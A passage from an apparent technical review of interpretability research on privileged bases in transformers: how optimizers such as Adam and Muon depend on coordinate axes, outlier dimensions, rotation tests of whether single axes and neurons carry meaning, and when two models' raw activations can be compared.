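The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and only the normalization layers act on each axis separately. A concept with a random direction in a stream of *d* dimensions should contribute about 1/√*d* of its length to each coordinate, which is less than 3 per cent for *d* = 1,280.

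### Why Adam depends on the axes

At each training step, the computer calculates the *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam, long the standard optimizer for transformers, keeps two running averages for every weight, *m* for its gradient and *v* for its squared gradient, and subtracts

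η *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. At the first step, *m* is the gradient and *v* is its square, so every weight moves by about η, whatever the size of its gradient.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Adam's first step is η times (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is η times (1, 0), which is η times (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. The two steps point in different directions, although the problem is the same, because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient. Squaring (3, 4) gives (9, 16), and rotating that gives (18.2, 2.4), but rotating first and then squaring gives (25, 0).

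Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and a second rotation. Muon splits the gradient, averaged over recent steps, in this way and sets every nonzero stretch to 1. If the averaged gradient is the single row (3, 4), its only stretch is its length, 5, so the step is (0.6, 0.8) in either set of axes.

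| Optimizer | Step for (3, 4), per unit of η | Step computed in rotated axes, then rotated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Muon | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a general test. Suppose an optimizer uses only the current gradient matrix *G*. Its steps rotate along with the columns of *G* if and only if they have the form

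*H*(*GG*ᵀ) *G*

where *H* is some matrix computed from *GG*ᵀ. A rotation *Q* turns *G* into *GQ* and leaves *GG*ᵀ unchanged, because *QQ*ᵀ is the identity, so the whole step is multiplied by *Q*. For gradient descent, *H* is a constant. For Muon without its averaging, it is (*GG*ᵀ)^(−1/2), which is 1/5 in the example. Averaging past gradients doesn't spoil the property, since a sum of rotated gradients is also rotated.

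Adam's updates do rotate with the parameters under the few rotations that only reorder axes and flip signs, such as the 90-degree turn from model A to model B in the first section.

### Outlier dimensions and their suspected cause

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates of the residual stream, called *outlier dimensions*, reach up to 20 times the size of any other. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input, with the most extreme values at the first token. QuaRot's rotations spread out these outlier dimensions before rounding.

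Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated them in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. That threshold is arbitrary, so they also used *kurtosis*, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

kurtosis = mean of (*x* − μ)⁴ / (mean of (*x* − μ)²)²

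Here *x* runs over the coordinates of one activation and μ is their average. If 500 coordinates are 1 and 500 are −1, the kurtosis is 1. Changing one coordinate to 20 raises the kurtosis to about 82.

Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis should be about 3, the value for a normal distribution, because the coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution, and so does a sum of many such directions. A higher value means that the axes are special, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that they are not. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. The high value must therefore come from how the activations lie relative to the native axes.

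They then tried removing possible causes by replacing LayerNorm with a version that has one gain for all axes and doesn't subtract the average. The extremes remained at least as strong. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) later found outliers with every type of normalization they tried, and the strongest outliers appeared with a type that had no learned gains.

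Another possible cause was the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Rotating all the matrices of a trained model barely changed its loss, so it doesn't need its original axes once trained. Elhage and his co-authors also trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and both learned as well as the original.

In the first model, all the blocks shared one rotation, so they computed in one set of axes and passed results to one another in a different set. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, but when the activations were rotated into the blocks' own axes, they had outliers much like the original model's. In the second model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly disappeared even in the blocks' own axes. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers compute in the same axes.

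The weights are also stored along these axes, and Adam scales each one separately. This scaling was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, but the researchers blamed it only tentatively, because they had not tried another optimizer.

### Changing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients. *Excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. They used such a small model because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

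Adam and gradient descent differ in more than their response to rotation, so this comparison leaves some doubt about which difference matters. Kaul and colleagues made a more controlled comparison using OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated axes and rotates the step back. It keeps Adam's separate scaling for each axis, but uses random axes instead of the native ones. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, some with a modified softmax that lets an attention head give almost no weight to any token.

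| Optimizer | Normalization | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One gain for all axes | Modified | 140 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | One gain for all axes | Modified | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain for all axes | Modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain per axis | Modified | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | One gain for all axes | Ordinary | 323 |

Models trained with OrthoAdam predicted text almost as well as those trained with Adam, so Adam's speed does not depend on producing outliers. The last two rows show that the outliers also have causes besides the optimizer. Separate gains scale each axis differently, which plausibly explains why they can bring outliers back. The effect of the ordinary softmax is harder to explain, since softmax acts on attention scores and not on the stream's coordinates. In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam cut the average kurtosis from 142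 to 20 at most positions, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token. The extreme values at the first token therefore seem to have a partly separate cause.

He and colleagues reached a similar view after reducing outliers in two ways. One was to train with SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in rotated axes derived from the gradients. On their version of kurtosis, where 1 means that all axes are equally large, SOAP reduced the average in one standard model from 61 to 5. The other was to keep Adam but remove the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard design but peaked below 10 in the new one. They conclude that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalization layers and an optimizer that scales each weight separately.

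How this combination produces the outliers is still unclear. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights were among those acting on the outlier axes, which suggests that Adam gives those weights unusually large updates. In experiments by He and colleagues, a lower learning rate or a larger ε in Adam reduced the outliers, which is consistent with large individual updates causing them.

### Identical functions that separate

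Outliers are a side effect visible in the activations. Singh tested whether the axes also affect which function Adam learns. He trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. Both models in a pair started as exactly the same function and received the same data in the same order, but in one of them he had rotated the queries and keys inside each attention head before training.

If the optimizer is rotation-equivariant, the two networks should compute the same function throughout training. Rounding errors can still make them diverge, so Singh also trained pairs that differed only by random noise of about one part in ten million.

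Under Adam, the rotated pairs separated about 10,000 times as far as the noise pairs at the first step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 per cent. These matrices are products of the query and key weights, and rotating both sets of weights leaves the product unchanged, so Adam had reached a different solution rather than the same one in other coordinates. Under gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close together as the noise pairs. Under Muon, both the rotated pairs and the noise pairs drifted apart later in training, which suggests that rounding was the cause.

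The difference also matters when merging two models by averaging their weights. On a text task, merging rotated pairs trained with Adam made predictions measurably worse, even after Singh realigned them. With rotation-equivariant optimizers, merging made predictions essentially no worse.

This experiment rotated the axes inside attention heads, not those of the residual stream, and it didn't measure outliers. It shows that Adam's result depends on the choice of coordinates, even when that choice doesn't change the function the network computes before training, but not that the finished model's axes are special or that the two solutions differ much in quality.

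### Does Adam need the native axes?

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested whether the native axes help Adam. As in OrthoAdam, they rotated the gradients, applied Adam and rotated the step back. A random rotation that mixed all of a model's weights slowed training by 16 per cent for GPT-2 and by 96 per cent for a small image transformer. Rotations within each layer slowed training less, and mixing only the weights that lead into the same unit did not slow it at all. Rotation barely affected a ResNet, an older image network that gains less from Adam.

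Under the full rotation, the averages of the squared gradients became more alike across weights. Adam then scales the updates to all the weights by similar amounts and loses much of its advantage. However, a rotation based on the structure of each layer's gradients made GPT-2 train faster than it did with the native axes. SOAP uses a similar idea.

This is consistent with the success of models with rotated streams. Elhage and his co-authors rotated the activations but left Adam working on the weights in their stored axes, whereas Maes and colleagues rotated the axes in which Adam works. A transformer can therefore compute and pass information in almost any axes, although its optimizer still works better in some of them.

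### Choosing a direction on purpose

Researchers can also break a symmetry deliberately. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, added untrained vectors to the queries and values in every attention head of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They drew new vectors for each batch from a distribution with a fixed mean, which gives each head a preferred direction. Adding a vector *b* to the queries adds *k* · *b* to the attention score of each key *k*, which multiplies that key's weight by *e*^(*k* · *b*) before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Rotating the queries and keys now changes the scores, unless *b* rotates too.

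The added vectors helped optimizers that use less memory than Adam, especially Energy Conserving Descent. This optimizer behaves like a ball rolling without friction, and the original symmetry lets it waste energy moving through equivalent weights. With the symmetry broken, its results on prediction and reasoning tests came close to those of the optimizer SOAP.

Some of the models' heads also learned keys that point along the new direction for meaningful classes of tokens, which increases the attention those tokens get. The direction was arbitrary at the start, so any meaning it has comes from training.

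### An unusual axis need not stand for a concept

Outlier dimensions are a different case, because high kurtosis means only that some coordinates are much larger than others. Showing that single axes match concepts requires separate evidence. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer and represent nothing in the text, since they are large on every input. A coordinate can be large on every input and still vary in an informative way, but Guda notes that researchers have so far described the residual stream's privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without identifying a function for it.

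None of this favours a particular axis in advance. Training starts from random weights, drawn in the same way for every axis of the stream. Reordering the axes gives an equally likely starting point, and Adam updates the reordered model in the same way as the original. Every axis therefore has the same chance of becoming an outlier. *Finding the Uncertainty Vector in GPT2 Scale Transformers* describes a case in which dimension 275 became special because of a small variation in the initial weights. In another run it could just as well have been dimension 12. This fits the finding in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) that the stream coordinates of independently trained transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation.

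Gradient descent doesn't push concepts away from the axes either. A commenter on the post by Caples and Neuhaus pointed out that it treats all directions the same, and that a random start is very unlikely to line up with the axes by chance. The commenter guessed that a model trained with Adam and then switched to gradient descent would keep its privileged basis.

### Models trained with Muon

Adam is no longer the only choice for large models. According to NVIDIA, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models, used Muon. Because Muon's updates don't depend on the choice of coordinate axes, such models might be expected to have no outlier dimensions.

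Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that Muon alone does not prevent outliers. In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 361 when they used Muon for all the weights. Developers usually train the embedding table with Adam because Muon is slower there and tends to give worse results, so the researchers kept Adam for the embeddings in their other Muon runs.

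In those runs, they tested giving each normalization layer a single gain and adding a learned matrix next to the embedding table to spread any outliers over many axes. The excess kurtosis ranged from 67 to 1,575 with neither or only one of these changes, and fell to 0.04 with both. A model trained this way on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers, and training took 2 per cent longer than with Adam.

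So we can't tell from the optimizer's name whether a current model has a privileged basis in its residual stream. A model trained with Muon may still have separate gains for each axis and embeddings trained with Adam. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) also lists several newer versions of Muon that add back separate scaling for each neuron or averages of squared gradients like Adam's. We have to measure the model's activations, and even a kurtosis of 3 would rule out only alignment that produces extreme values. In the MLP blocks, the neurons remain a privileged basis under any optimizer, because the nonlinearity is part of the function the network computes.

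## Whether single neurons and axes carry meaning

To test whether single axes carry meaning, researchers compare a network's native axes with randomly rotated ones. A linear probe can recover the same information from either set, so if the native axes match concepts better, the difference comes from the choice of axes.

### The rotation test

Suppose a latent space has two axes and holds four sentences. The French sentences lie at (1, 1) for past tense and (1, −1) for present tense. The English sentences lie at (−1, 1) for past tense and (−1, −1) for present tense. The first axis has a correlation of 1 with "French". Rotating the space anticlockwise by 45 degrees moves the points to (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Each axis now mixes language with tense and has a correlation of about 0.71 with "French". A probe that adds the two coordinates still identifies the French sentences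 perfectly.

If the concepts had pointed in random directions, a random rotation would make no difference on average. A drop after rotation is therefore evidence that the concepts were closer to the native axes than they would be by chance.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions that the same test can answer. The question of content is whether an axis matches a concept that people can name. The question of convergence is whether the same axes recur in a separately trained network or in a brain. An axis can recur in many networks even if nobody can name what it responds to. To test convergence, researchers pair each axis with its closest counterpart in the other system, regardless of position, without assuming that the fifth coordinate means the same in both.

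### Early results from image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference in meaning between single units and random directions. Using networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, they picked out the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for random directions. In both cases, the images in each group had something visible in common, such as a diagonal stroke. They concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that contains most of the meaning.

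They judged this by eye, which is a weak test. An image network tends to place similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the units that matched human labels. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions with the strongest 0.5 per cent of its activations and measured how well these overlapped with each label. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, a lamp covers 200 and 60 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 60 out of the 240 pixels that belong to either, or 0.25. They counted a unit as a detector if its overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

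They applied this to 256 units in AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes. A random rotation lost no information, but it cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80 per cent. Partial rotations cut it by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

The two results are compatible because images along a random direction can share a recognisable property even though single units match nameable concepts much more often. Other directions may still explain a network better than its units do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's units with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and finds that the units explain the network less completely and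 are harder for people to interpret.

These studies tested content within one network, while *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) tested convergence between networks. For two networks with the same number of units, its score is the average correlation between units after the best one-to-one pairing. For networks of different sizes, a unit may divide its weight among several partners, but every unit must take part. This prevents a wide network from scoring as similar to every other network. For example, suppose networks X and Y have nothing in common and Z contains a copy of each. X and Y would both match Z perfectly if each of their units could pick its best partner in Z, but the soft matching score gives each of them 0.5.

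One study compared pairs of image networks that differed in random seed, architecture or training data, and gradually rotated the axes of one network in each pair. In every comparison, the networks matched best on their native axes, and the match worsened as the rotation increased.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, were more sceptical that independently trained networks converge on the same units. They first confirmed that the axes matter within a network by rotating the values entering a layer's nonlinearity, freezing that layer and retraining the later ones. The later layers couldn't undo the rotation, and accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had kept random weights. But when they paired the units of two independently trained networks, the match was far from perfect and hardly improved in networks up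 to 32 times as wide. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

Khosla and Williams measured the match against that of a rotated copy, whereas Brown and colleagues measured it against a perfect match and against untrained networks. Together, the two studies suggest that image networks share some preference for particular axes but do not all use the same set.

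### The residual stream of twelve language models

The axes of a transformer's residual stream are a harder case because, unlike the units in these image networks, they don't pass through a nonlinearity. De Varda and colleagues tested them in 12 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Pythia and Mamba. Mamba isn't a transformer, but it also passes a running vector from layer to layer.

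They gave the models 627 ordinary sentences and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because the extreme activations at these tokens inflated the results. Comparing two models then took four steps:

1. For each axis of the target model, find the one axis of the source model whose values correlate with it most strongly across the training sentences. A strong negative correlation also counts.
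2. Keep these pairs fixed and measure their correlations on sentences held out from the first step.
3. Average the correlations over all the target's axes.
4. Rotate the source model's activations at random and repeat the whole procedure.

Several target axes may match the same source axis. Khosla and Williams criticise this kind of matching for favouring wide networks. This bias affects the absolute scores, but it can't explain a drop in score after rotation, because rotating a model doesn't change its width.

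De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. A full random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 on the native axes to 0.25, a difference of 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the correlation fell for all 12 pairs. The second Pythia-160M had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others.

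Random axes score as high as 0.25 partly because the two models arrange sentences in similar ways, so even a random direction in one captures information that the other also has. Each target axis is also matched with the best of hundreds of candidates, which raises the score. The rotated score measures this shared geometry, and only the excess over it is evidence about the axes.

### Brain responses and linguistic features

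De Varda and colleagues applied the same procedure to brain recordings of people reading the same sentences in a scanner, from two experiments with 384 and 243 sentences. The targets were *voxels*, small cubes of tissue in the brain regions that respond to language. Rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (17 per cent) in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27 per cent) in the second. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

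These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even among the most reliable fifth of the voxels, a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131. The second result also depends on how the researchers did the matching. The drop became marginal when they matched only on positive correlations, and they attribute this to an oddity in the late layers of the largest GPT-2.

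To test for content, they replaced the other system with five sets of linguistic labels. The results below show how much the best native axis outperformed the best rotated one, and the score after the best rotation they could find.

| Property | Example | Native minus random | Best rotation | Models where native was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | Right or wrong ending on an invented word | 0.038 | 0.68 | 11 of 12 |
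| Syntax | Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 0.78 | 12 of 12 |
| Categories | "Caterpillars, and other insects" or "gems" | 0.046 | 0.59 | 10 of 12 |
| Perception | How strongly people associate a word with sight, smell and so on | 0.054 | 0.60 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotion | How pleasant, arousing or controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 0.60 | 9 of 12 |

The native axes also made the labels easier to read from a few coordinates. The researchers fitted a linear probe for each label, and in every model the kurtosis of the probe weights was higher on the native axes than on rotated ones. They had first rescaled every axis to the same variance, so the large values of the outlier dimensions do not directly explain the difference.

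### What "partially canonical" means

In this test, axes would be *arbitrary* if a random rotation made no difference, and *canonical* if no rotation could improve the match. De Varda and colleagues call the axes of language models *partially canonical* because they fall between the two. To find the upper limit of the match, they used gradient descent to search for the best rotation and scored it on held-out data. This rotation gave a better match than the native axes on every target in all 12 models.

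For the linguistic labels, this upper limit is a demanding standard. A rotation can align one axis with the best direction for a label, so reading that axis amounts to using a probe. To match it, a native axis would have to do as well as a probe that uses the whole space. A single rotation fitted to all 16 labelling tasks at once did nearly as well as separate rotations, with no score differing by more than 0.015. That is plausible because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room to give many concepts an axis each, although training doesn't arrange them this way.

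In the brain data, the native axes came closer to the limit. In the first experiment, the average correlations across all language voxels were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The native axes were therefore about a third of the way from random to best, and the second experiment gave a similar fraction.

The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the target axis, and 0.25 for about 6 per cent. Every pair in the comparison between models includes Pythia-160M, so the 12 pairs are not independent. The wider evidence is stronger. The native axes had the higher average score for all eight targets at each of four depths in the network, and the difference was statistically significant in 28 of the 32 cases.

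Studying single axes of the residual stream therefore reveals slightly more than studying random directions, but misses most of what a probe could find. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the axes are completely arbitrary, but it supports using directions rather than single axes for most purposes. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that the streams of separately trained transformers differ by what looks like a random rotation, since an effect this small would be easy to miss.

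### When the preference appears

De Varda and colleagues also followed the preference during training by comparing two copies of each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The copies were trained with different seeds and compared at 29 points in training. Before training, the native axes matched better than random ones by 0.003 on average, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the advantage was 0.014. Most of the increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens of text.

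In all but the smallest size, the overall match between the copies peaked early, fell and partly recovered, while the advantage of the native axes kept growing slowly. In the larger models, the copies' arrangements of sentences became more alike throughout training, according to a measure that ignores rotation. How similar the copies are in geometry is therefore at least partly separate from how well their axes match.

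Training must produce most of the preference, and de Varda and colleagues name Adam as one possible source. They also suggest that an axis of the stream might acquire content by taking on the responses of a few MLP neurons that supply most of its input, and that those neurons may be similar across models. They have not tested this.

The preference is much stronger in perception. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that higher visual areas favour the same axes across people, with separate responses to faces, places and food. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues) compared such areas with artificial networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in that comparison came much closer to the best rotation than they do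 in language models. This may be because one activation in a language model has to serve grammar, meaning and reasoning at the same time, which leaves less room for an axis per concept.

### Circuits made of neurons

Each MLP neuron, unlike an axis of the residual stream, has its own nonlinearity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of coordinates.

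They looked for *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They estimated how much each unit in Llama 3.1 8B affected the choice, kept the highest-ranked units and replaced each of the others with its average value. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains after this replacement. If the full model favours "are" by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.6, and a model with every unit averaged by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9.

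Earlier comparisons described an MLP block by its output, after the second matrix has converted the neurons' values into the residual stream's coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' values before that step, for the same block and inputs, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They think the circuits are smaller because the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis, which the output coordinates lack.

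With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. The whole model has more than 450,000 neurons. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. This weakens one reason for using sparse autoencoders, which need extra training and only approximate the model's activations.

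Finding a small circuit shows that few neurons matter for a task, but each of those neurons could still have more than one meaning. Arora and colleagues also offer some evidence about what the neurons represent. When the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represent the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their values changes the answer.

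### One main job per neuron

Most researchers had stopped looking for meaning in single neurons because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation for this was superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemanticity as one of the main reasons for preferring directions, since a combination of neurons can often isolate a concept that no single neuron does.

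*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, an image network in which a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The superposition account held that later neurons would recover the car concept from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata reports that none do.

The essay's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, because a neuron in newer gated designs can either add or subtract its output vector. About 90 per cent of these halves have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

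On this account, many of the remaining oddities arise because neurons expand what they detect in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected unrelated things.

The essay's strongest evidence comes from image networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older network, were easy to interpret. When Cammarata added later architectural improvements but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, these changes should not have removed it.

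The 90 per cent figure is much less certain. Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one person might count these as one thing while another counts three.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's follow-up to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons' activations in these blocks to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than their others.

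This kind of sparsity depends on the axes. Deleting the three smallest coordinates of (8, 0, 0, 0) changes nothing. The Hadamard rotation used in compression turns that vector into (4, 4, 4, 4), where deleting any three coordinates removes three quarters of the squared length.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions:

- A second model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
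- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing a neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired. This applies to strong activations.
- Text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Such scores need a comparison with random directions, because Szegedy and colleagues had shown that random directions can also look meaningful. The study includes this comparison in its analysis of what neurons do in circuits, but the 95 per cent figure compares matching text with random text. That figure alone therefore doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe than other directions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

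### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what neurons add to the residual stream.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the technique. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off, or moved their outputs to other layers, to see what changed.

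One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model's output toward "John" for both a question about password-cracking software (the program is called John the Ripper) and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description based on the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons and still be readable, although earlier researchers had seen this dependence as a sign that single neurons explain little.

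The other main finding is that neurons write in a nearly fixed basis across layers. Moving a neuron's output to a different layer left its meaning roughly the same over most of the network. The shared residual stream makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because later layers could learn to read the same direction differently. If they mostly don't, researchers can compare neurons from different layers by comparing their output vectors.

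This fixed basis is a set of directions with stable meanings, mostly unrelated to the stream's native axes. An output vector such as (0.5, 1) changes the stream's values along more than one axis at once. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning even though the individual numbers it changes in the stream have almost none.

Neurons also have practical uses. In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons to serve as detectors of harmful text. These found more of it than searching by keyword or by similarity did, but classifiers fitted to labelled examples were usually better still. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neither use required additional training, and random directions would be unlikely to perform this well.

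### The case for superposition

The new studies challenge superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible cause of it. A network without superposition could give every concept its own perpendicular direction and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions did not line up with the neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore would not establish superposition, although finding that each neuron represents a single concept would count against both ideas for the neurons.

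Superposition could hold in the residual stream even if it fails for the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons, but its residual stream has only 4,096 axes. If even a tenth of the neurons write distinct concepts to it, the stream carries at least ten times as many concepts as it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. The neuron findings may therefore be evidence for superposition in the stream.

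More generally, a commenter on *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that if only a few concepts occur at a time, a well-trained network would waste capacity by not sharing dimensions among them. The commenter, who comes from mathematics, was surprised that matching one neuron to one concept works at all. The argument also applies to neurons, but Cammarata answers that networks short of neurons use coarser concepts, with one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. This happened in image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes, but we don't yet know whether it holds as widely in language models.

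Another objection is that a neuron's role on the ordinary text researchers use may differ from its role on a prompt unlike anything in their sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. Goodfire's deletions raised the loss only slightly, but that figure is an average over text, so it could hide a large effect on a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations.

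The two groups of studies also set different standards. De Varda and colleagues asked whether an axis does better than a random direction, and an axis can pass that test while mixing many concepts. Cammarata, Goodfire, and Shone and Dunlap asked whether a neuron has a single job, which is a much stronger claim and harder to score objectively. Both the architecture and the circuit results support treating single neurons as meaningful, though the share with one clear job is uncertain. For axes of the residual stream, the evidence supports only a slight preference over random directions, and directions in general remain the better unit of study.

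## When the raw activations of two models can be compared

A *raw comparison* matches the activations of two models by position, pairing the first coordinate of one with the first coordinate of the other, and so on. Subtracting one model's activation from another's and taking the cosine between them are both raw comparisons. Moving a probe or steering vector to another model unchanged relies on the same matching. De Varda and colleagues found that native axes agree slightly across language models, but they let each axis pair with an axis in any position, so their result doesn't justify matching by position. Whether a raw comparison makes sense depends mainly on where the two sets of weights came from.

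### Where a shared frame comes from

Two models share a *frame* if each position in their activations means the same in both. Suppose a base model places "dog" at (0.8, 0.6), and *fine-tuning* (further training on new data) moves it to (0.9, 0.5). The difference is (0.1, −0.1), with a length of 0.14. If we rotate both models anticlockwise by 90 degrees, the difference becomes (0.1, 0.1) and its length stays the same. If we rotate only the fine-tuned model, the difference becomes (−1.3, 0.3), with a length of 1.33, although both models give the same outputs as before.

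We therefore can't tell from the outputs whether the subtraction is meaningful. This matters in practice because compression methods such as SliceGPT and QuaRot rotate the residual stream, so a compressed copy can give nearly the same answers as the original while its raw activations look unrelated.

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and so from its axes, and tends not to rotate them. The loss is the same for every rotated version of a model, so the gradient has no component along a rotation of the whole stream. Adam can still drift along such a rotation because its steps depend on the axes, but the drift doesn't lower the loss.

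From the most to the least comparable, the cases are:

| Pair of models | Frame they share | Subtraction and raw cosine |
|---|---|---|
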